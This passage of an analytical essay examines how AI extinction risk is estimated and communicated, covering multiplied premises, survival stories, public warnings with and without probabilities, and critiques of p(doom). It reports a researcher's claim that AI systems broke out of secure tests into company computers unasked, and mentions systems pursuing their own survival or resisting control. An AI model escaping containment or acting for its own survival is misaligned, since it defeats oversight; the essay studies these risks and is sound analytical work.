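- people reliably detect and disable any systems that do have the goal of destroying it (oversight).

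Humanity survives if any one of these succeeds, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If a, b, c and d are their chances of success, each assuming that those before it have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d).

An optimist who gives each one a 90 per cent chance gets a chance of destruction of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A pessimist who gives each one 10 per cent gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Someone who gives each one 50 per cent gets 6.25 per cent. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which differ less than threefold.

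Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is too confident, because all four routes to survival face serious problems. Companies are putting large amounts of money and talent into improving AI, and a ban would need worldwide agreement even though each country could gain by continuing. AI systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to work for the few thousand years that the paper considers, and a 1 per cent risk of failure each century adds up to 26 per cent over three thousand years.

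They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance can get a lower figure only by giving alignment or oversight more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding if neither plateau happens, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Whether that much confidence is justified depends on the evidence about alignment and oversight. The 5 per cent figure is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's, because it covers thousands of years and counts as "destruction" outcomes in which people survive but can't make meaningful choices.

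The paper says that its approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. This goes further than Betz's falsificationism because it treats destruction as the default outcome, rather than only as a possibility until someone rules it out.

### The dispute over multiplying premises

All these totals depend on how the argument is divided into stages, as Mueller's total did when he counted twenty barriers to a terrorist bomb. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their chances. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages,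 Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but the chance implied by prediction markets was 74 per cent.

Yudkowsky finds three faults in this kind of reasoning. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can bring the overall probability close to zero by adding stages.

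Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account when estimating each later one, and had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called multiplying the probabilities of stages a fallacy. One election is weak evidence against the method, and a forecaster who had given Silver's later stages higher chances could have multiplied them safely.

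Soares makes the same charge against Carlsmith. Someone who puts every premise close to 50 per cent will get about 1.6 per cent from six premises and 12.5 per cent from three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent from both versions of his argument, but he had tried to make his figures consistent, so the match is not an independent check. A reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5 per cent implies about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high to that reader.

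Carlsmith answers that a forecast with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Some events require several things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thinks the AI argument needs about three: someone must build the systems, alignment must be difficult, and people must fail to deal with that difficulty.

Assuming doom unless several conditions are met can push the estimate of risk up in the same way. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. If these conditions have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which he does not present as his own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were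 met. If it had a 30 per cent chance of surviving in those cases (an invented figure), the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + (0.775 × 0.3), or about 46 per cent.

The estimate based on survival stories is sensitive to the same choices. If each of the four ways to survive has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. Adding a fifth way with the same chance would halve that to 3.1 per cent. Splitting oversight into two necessary steps, detecting dangerous systems and disabling them, each with a 50 per cent chance, would instead raise it to 9.4 per cent. Carlsmith's total is too low if he has left out routes to disaster, while the total from *AI Survival Stories* is too high if the paper leaves out routes to survival. A critic can write the argument both ways and revise the inputs if the totals disagree.

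### How the AI systems of 2026 affect the premises

Carlsmith published his figures before ChatGPT existed. By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks in software and research, and the best systems outperformed specialists at some of these tasks. This supports his premises about feasibility and incentives. It also weakens the hope of a technical plateau, which Cappelen and colleagues already doubted because AI systems had improved predictably as developers used more computing power.

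The premises about alignment and power-seeking are more disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usual case for them is too weak. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system that doesn't want it enough to disempower humanity.

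Thorstad also thinks language models have weakened an older worry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that, to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model rejected it as unnecessarily harmful. Researchers have also seen simple systems learn the wrong goal, such as one that learned to collect keys in a game and ignored the chests that the keys opened. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

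This is good evidence that advanced systems can understand what people want, but weaker evidence about what they will do. GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, and a system hiding its aims might give the same answer. As Häggström argued against Pinker, a system could understand its makers' wishes and have no motive to follow them. Thorstad also calls GPT-4o "far from the best model", so its answer is little evidence about the agents of 2026.

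Thorstad gives no probabilities, but we can use Carlsmith's premises to estimate how far Thorstad's objections would have to lower them. If feasibility and incentives are now certain, cutting the alignment premise from 40 to 10 per cent still leaves an overall probability of 2.5 per cent. Also cutting the premise about damaging power-seeking from 65 to 20 per cent would leave about 0.8 per cent, just below the probability at which Mueller would take the risk of a terrorist bomb very seriously.

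## How often prominent extinction warnings state a probability

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, but most people come across the extinction argument in open letters, interviews and social media posts, which often say only that AI could cause a catastrophe. Of the fourteen prominent warnings compared below, four state a probability, and none of the four shows how its author reached it.

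### What earlier studies counted

No published study appears to have counted how many public warnings of extinction give a probability. In the closest study, a review of academic work titled *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large research databases in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates to be "very widespread", but do not say how many papers contain them.

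Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look objective. Mueller made almost the opposite complaint, that security planners prepared for worst cases without asking how likely they were. The review also left out blogs, books and open letters, where much of the public argument takes place.

Two other projects come close to measuring how often warnings state a probability. Horvathova, in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, studied how British news media portray AI as an existential threat to learn whose voices the coverage includes, but did not set out to check whether it gives odds. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects figures from interviews, surveys and posts, but it lists only people who gave numbers, so it can't show how many others warned without giving one.

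### Fifteen warnings compared

The table below covers fifteen well-known statements made between 2023 and 2026. They are not a random sample, so a different selection would give different proportions. The list may overstate how often people state a probability, because journalists frequently repeat the estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and Elon Musk.

Three of the statements are joint appeals about advanced AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the first two. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments and warned of machines that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranks "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" with preventing pandemics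 and nuclear war. The third, from October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

Several more warnings date from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Maxwell (2026) quotes both posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, posted a longer explanation of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress.

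The remarks by Hinton, Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano come from two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The first also includes a figure Amodei gave in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's remark comes from Brookings. The Chinese warning is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal.

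A statement counts as giving a number only if it gives a probability for the harm itself. For essays and interviews, the table covers only the passage that names the danger, so a figure elsewhere in the piece would not count.

| Warning | Number | Event | Time span | Condition | Derivation | Form of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | Machines replace people; loss of control of civilisation | None | Companies develop such machines | None | Bare possibility |
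| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | None | Extinction | None | None | None | Bare possibility |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None | Several harms, up to extinction | None | Companies build superintelligence | None | Bare possibility |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade | None | None | Bare possibility |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10 per cent | All humans die | Next decade | None | None | Stated estimate |
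| Marks, September 2026 | None | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None | None | Bare possibility |
| Christiano, September 2026 | None, but "I expect" | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | None | Estimate in words |
| Amodei, 2025 interview | 25 per cent | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | None | Stated estimate |
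| Amodei, September 2026 essay | None | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | None | None | None | Bare possibility |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | None | Threat to human survival | None | An intelligence explosion | None | Bare possibility |
| Hinton | 10 to 20 per cent | Extinction | None | None | None | Stated estimate |
| Musk | Up to 20 per cent | "Doom", not defined | None | None | None | Stated estimate |
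| Bengio | None | An AI system pursues its own survival | None | Developers give a generally intelligent system goals | None | Bare possibility |
| Altman, September 2026 | None | None named | None | None | None | None of the four |
| Fields medallists' letter, September 2026 | None | Damage to mathematics | None | None | None | Not an extinction warning |

The table includes the mathematicians' letter because its title could lead readers to mistake it for an extinction warning. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal wrote the letter and that more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The "misalignment" is between the technology industry and mathematics, as Howlett explains in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’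 letter*, takes its main argument to be that producing answers ever faster could crowd out understanding.

Of the remaining fourteen warnings, eight say only that the harm could happen or that there is a risk of it. Some are borderline. The Statement on AI Risk comes close to a stakes argument because it compares AI with nuclear war, but it does not claim that even a small probability would be enough. The passage from Bengio explains a danger but does not call for action. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which expresses uncertainty but does not name a disaster.

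The word "could" implies very little about likelihood. But Coxon also wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Ranking AI above nuclear weapons requires judging how likely each catastrophe is as well as how bad it would be. Moving from the first claim to the second without evidence for the second treats a possible catastrophe as a probable one.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon's argument as more specific than the summaries of it. According to the article, Coxon said that researchers can see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. If that is true, it removes one reason to think the danger is small, which is that companies would stop in time. It is less informative about whether the systems would be dangerous in the first place.

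Marks gives evidence on that point but no number, writing that AI systems from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and into real companies' computers, although nobody had asked them to. Marks adds that developers can "nudge" systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. Readers can check the first claim and dispute how strongly it supports a forecast of extinction. A warning without a probability can therefore still contain evidence about likelihood, but readers have to decide how much that evidence should raise their estimate.

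An author who leaves out a probability may still have one in mind. Amodei gave 25 per cent in a 2025 interview, but the opening of his 2026 essay lists the dangers and calls them "serious" without giving a probability.

### Joint statements and individual figures

None of the three joint appeals states a probability, while four of the ten statements by individuals do. The Qiushi essay is in neither group because it represents an institution. The difference is only weak evidence of a pattern, because if the four probabilities had been distributed at random among these thirteen statements, the joint appeals would have had none about 29 per cent of the time.

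Bareis and colleagues name Hinton and Musk among the signatories of the 2023 appeals. Both have given probabilities when speaking for themselves, perhaps partly because an interviewer can ask for a number and a reader of a petition cannot.

Another likely reason warnings omit a probability is that signatories disagree about it. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, far above Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent. A letter that gave 15 per cent would misrepresent Yampolskiy, and one that said "at least 10 per cent" would exclude anyone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent. The signatories would also have to agree on what counts as doom and by when. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom), so they could not resolve the disagreement by calculation.

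Leaving the probability out of an extinction warning lets more people sign it but also hides how much they disagree. Two people who sign the same warning might differ a hundredfold on the probability of extinction. Carlsmith preferred numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" partly because numbers make disagreement more productive.

Companies may use words instead of numbers for similar reasons. Maxwell reports that Anthropic's August 2026 safety report found a low risk that highly capable AI would conduct research on its own with catastrophic results, though the company was less confident of this than before. Hubinger's figure does not contradict that finding, because Hubinger also considers the risk from existing models low and is worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

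Coxon offers a less flattering explanation, that many executives and senior researchers choose phrases that "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Marks likewise writes that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both had worked inside these companies, which gives their testimony some weight, but outsiders cannot check private conversations. Careful wording can also have motives other than concealment. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns against "doomerism", which includes thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way, and recalls that sensational voices had made a backlash inevitable.

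### Different events in the same list

Even when people give probabilities, they are often estimating different outcomes. Axios said that influential figures had "echoed" Hubinger's position for years, then listed Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, Musk's risk of up to 20 per cent, and Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". A reader could easily conclude that Amodei thinks extinction more likely than Hinton does.

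The figures do not show this, because Amodei's 25 per cent could also cover outcomes such as dictatorship or war, and he did not say in the remark how much of it he assigned to extinction.

Reports also differ on what Hinton's number refers to. Axios reports a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, whereas Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the same range for "AI-driven catastrophe". Simon Fraser University advises caution when comparing the figures it has collected, partly because definitions of "doom" vary. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

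Two estimates of 10 per cent can describe very different risks if they cover different time spans. Ord's one in ten for existential catastrophe covers a hundred years, and Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent covers ten. If Ord's risk were the same in every decade, it would be about 1 per cent per decade, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's. A 10 per cent risk in every decade would add up to about 65 per cent over a century. The risk from AI may not be spread evenly, since much of it could fall in the years when superintelligence first appears. Axios lists figures for Hinton, Musk and Amodei without time spans, so they can't be converted in this way.

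Hubinger's post is similarly ambiguous. It says that "AI could kill all humans" and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The word "it" could refer to AI killing everyone or to AI becoming able to do so. The second claim is much weaker, because a system might be able to kill everyone and never do it. The first reading is more natural, and most reporters adopted it. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, preserves the ambiguity by keeping both the probability and the "could".

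### How the September 2026 exchange spread

Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on Tuesday 8 September. Critics of AI companies often suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. Coxon denied this in the post and told Axios the next day that he had left two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes a financial motive less likely but does not make the forecast more accurate.

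Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Lichtenberg compares it with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days.

According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. The number may have helped, but it cannot fully explain the reaction, because Hinton had already given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent without a comparable response. A serving head of alignment research also said that his employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is alarming even without a percentage. Lichtenberg also points to the political mood. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents had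 said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, so many people were already hostile to the industry.

Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

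The estimate changed as news outlets repeated it. Maxwell's article opens with a 10 per cent chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. One Axios article reduced the claim to a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, which would be true even if the chance were one in a billion. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) has a page title in which a senior official "admits" that the risk is greater than 10 per cent, which makes the estimate sound like a measurement that Hubinger had disclosed. The Next Web more carefully described the figure as a personal estimate and not a company forecast. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as a threat in an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

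Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. Fortune (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked countries the same week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

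Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him describing a "doom loop" of fears about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms.

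None of these reported responses includes a probability of extinction. Cruz may have been reacting to how bad extinction would be, to Hubinger's estimate, or to both, so his phrase does not show that he neglected probability. The demand for a "cast-iron guarantee" is more revealing because, taken literally, it would require companies to rule out disaster altogether, whether the risk was 10 per cent or one in a million.

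### Whether dismissals give numbers

People who dismiss the danger seem no more willing to give a probability. None of six prominent dismissals includes one, though these too were selected, not randomly sampled. The six include Michael's and an old remark, attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI may be like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The remark suggests that the problem is far in the future, but not how likely it is to occur.

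In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) contrasts the technology industry's "imaginary" doomsday scenarios with a real confrontation between nuclear powers. A recent near miss is better evidence than a scenario. But every future catastrophe is imaginary, including the nuclear war that the confrontation might have caused, so calling the industry's scenarios imaginary does not show that they are less probable.

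The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's safety proposals would restrict Anthropic's competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely and perhaps to discount Amodei's testimony. But a company can profit from a true warning, and the argument doesn't affect the evidence from people who have no commercial interest.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun comes closest to an estimate. He told Axios that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The comparison gives an upper limit to anyone with an estimate for nuclear war. If that estimate were 2 per cent this century, LeCun's view would put AI doom well below 2 per cent. But ranking two unprecedented catastrophes is itself a guess about their likelihood, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that any such guess is wild.

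A critic who thinks any probability of extinction is meaningless can consistently refuse to give one. Someone who calls the danger "remote", as Brookings called the prospect of general intelligence and superintelligence in July 2025, cannot use that defence, because "remote" is itself an estimate. It is also a vague one, since readers cannot tell whether it means 5 per cent or one in a million. Mueller, by contrast, put odds on twenty barriers to a terrorist bomb, so critics could recalculate his answer.

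Brookings did give reasons that readers can check. It cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. By September 2026 the second reason was out of date, as Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" in the ability of AI systems to work independently and speed up AI research. Readers who thought the danger remote for that reason should now think it less remote, but Brookings gave no probability for them to revise.

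## Whether a probability of extinction means anything

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction by AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but did not show how he derived the figure. Within about a week, critics objected that the number added only an air of authority to the word "could". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that the figure sounds scientific, as though Hubinger knew something others did not. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

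Some people who are used to giving such numbers share the worry. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that in the online community where p(doom) became popular, "20 per cent" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people meet probabilities in rain forecasts and surgery odds, which come from well-understood procedures, so they assume an AI expert's number does too. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed that a portfolio had a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust, even if the guess was sincere.

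A forecaster could answer these complaints by calling the estimate a guess, but that would not answer the more basic objection that nobody has good grounds for any particular number.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts, but they think a government that restricts what people may do must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a probability without good grounds can't justify it. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

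One way to estimate a probability is by induction from a reference class, a group of similar past cases such as the houses in a fire insurer's records. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20 per cent or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, the main uncertainties. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably suggest a very low risk, but only for existing technology.

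Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities, agrees in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that reference classes settle little here. He points out that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero, but that a more intelligent species of human ancestor has replaced the one before it about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The record of inventions is also less reassuring than it looks, because if each had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving all hundred.

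Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for technology and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs as much as the brain, but that assumption is shakier than any in the asteroid model and has no bearing on loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises cover loss of control, but the probabilities he assigns to them are judgements.

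That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still ask people to trust it because of past successes. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and exaggerating rare dangers barely affects a forecaster's score under the usual methods.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, each would need about a hundred million.

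These numbers are so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. A test with only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. Exaggeration of rare dangers is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other point still holds, because a good score on earthquakes and bank failures might be no evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction.

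They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

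Even a sound number might not help a policymaker who has no intuition for what it means. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times smaller. They think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They strongly disagree with the Statement on AI Risk, but praise its bluntness in giving no number.

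### What such forecasts are for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what anyone hopes to achieve by exchanging p(doom) estimates. He quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The two remarks are consistent if Hinton meant only that the evidence does not exclude 10 per cent. In that case, the evidence may not exclude 1 or 30 per cent either.

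Harford observes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes. One astrologer reportedly saved his life by telling Louis XI of France that he would die three days before the king. Motives like these are a reason to check a forecast, but one made for attention can still be right.

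Some forecasts help people decide, especially where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather. But even an accurate forecast may leave out what they need to know. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering what form it would take. Much of that demand turned out to be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10 per cent would still not know whether to worry more about a system escaping its developers or about a dictator using one.

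### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI risk with money at stake. Pinker declined, and asked in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) whether bets should be over "verifiable predictions" instead of audience votes. A bet on extinction fails that test, because anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to collect.

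In reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, cited predictions that people could check. In 2022 he had expected later versions of OpenAI's GPT to do simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong. By his account, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 then did them easily. This is some evidence that Alexander is the better judge of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that his being right about GPT does not show that he is good at estimating the chance of extinction.

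In November, Pinker noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and remarked that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison makes the estimate look absurd, but it also treats it as meaningful, because a meaningless number could not be higher or lower than the odds on Rubio. Pinker adds that Alexander has given no dates. Alexander gave none for his 2023 estimate of 33 per cent, but his *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) gives 20 per cent for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

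*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026), a commentary in Rand's voice, attributes to Pinker the reply that probabilities of extinction are "moods with decimal points". There is some truth in this. Carlsmith's estimate varied partly with his mood, and Alexander's has gone from 33 per cent to 20 and then, according to Robbins, to between 25 and 30. But Alexander's estimates have stayed within a factor of two, while different forecasters' estimates can differ a hundredfold, which looks more like lasting disagreement than changing moods.

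### The case for giving a number anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They object that existing estimates of the risk of extinction from AI lack justification, but accept that this could change.

Alexander's simplest argument is that numbers are clearer than words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and might say the same of reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A space agency might act differently on a 5 per cent chance than on a 25 per cent one, but "unlikely" covers both, and "could" is even vaguer.

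He also denies that stating a probability amounts to claiming knowledge. The chance of heads is 50 per cent for a fair coin, and also for one you suspect is biased if you don't know which way. The figure describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Valentine argues that most listeners will not think to ask.

Probabilities also help people make choices. In Alexander's example, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, puts a 17 per cent chance on the impeachment of an American president. An oil trader who acted on the team's figures would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. Traders can confirm this because many such questions are eventually settled. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus makes a similar point in reply to Narayanan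 and Kapoor, arguing that stated probabilities show who predicts AI progress well. Neither argument shows that anyone's estimate of extinction is accurate.

But people must choose even when they lack accurate estimates. If someone rejects a pause that would cause 50 million deaths because they think it would save fewer lives than that, they are making a judgement about probability, even if they never state one. They are assuming that the pause would lower the chance of extinction by less than 0.625 percentage points, the threshold from the earlier example.

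### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is Alexander's name for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imagined future, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

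Alexander compares this to seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approach the Earth. People would not relax just because they didn't know what to expect. It would be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as studying us or buying uranium, and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone was only 1 per cent. It would also be a mistake to treat the danger as zero until someone proved it was real. Alexander recalls people saying early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was "no evidence" of spread between humans, before anyone had studied the question.

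Alexander's objection to counting scenarios is also a problem for his own view that total ignorance means a probability of 50 per cent. Extinction gets 50 per cent if the only other outcome is survival, but a third if the outcomes are extinction, permanent dictatorship and prosperity. Alexander says that people know enough about technology to start well below 50 per cent for AI, so his estimate does not depend on the 50 per cent rule. But ignorance does not support any particular probability, or a conclusion of safety.

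Cowen could reply that he was recommending a policy, not promising safety. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, perhaps nobody can foresee whether caution would help. That is fair, but this uncertainty is no more a reason to go ahead than to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar problem, because they say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

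### A range in place of a number

Two forecasts of 10 per cent can deserve different responses if one rests on much better evidence. Alexander is dismissive of "meta-probabilities", or probabilities that a probability is correct, but imprecise probability is another way to record the difference. A person gives a range of all the probabilities they think the evidence allows, instead of a single number. They would give 50 per cent for heads on a fair coin, but might give 10 to 90 per cent if the coin's bias were unknown, without claiming that the middle of the range is likelier than the ends.

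One option is then clearly better than another if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. Suppose a government accepts a range of 0.1 to 20 per cent for the probability of extinction by AI this century. The table reuses the invented figure of five million lives saved each year by AI medicine and counts only people alive today. The shares of risk removed are also invented.

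| Precaution | Share of the risk removed | Lives lost to delay | Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.1 per cent | Expected lives saved if the risk is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of safety tests | A tenth | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 160 million |
| Ten-year pause that every country observes | Half | 50 million | 4 million | 800 million |
| Ten-year pause that secret projects evade | A fiftieth | 50 million | 0.16 million | 32 million |

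The tests prevent more deaths than they cause at every probability in the range, and the pause that secret projects evade never does. The pause that every country observes is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.25 per cent. People who put the risk at 2 and 20 per cent therefore have no reason to disagree about these policies, though both disagree with someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent about the pause that every country observes.

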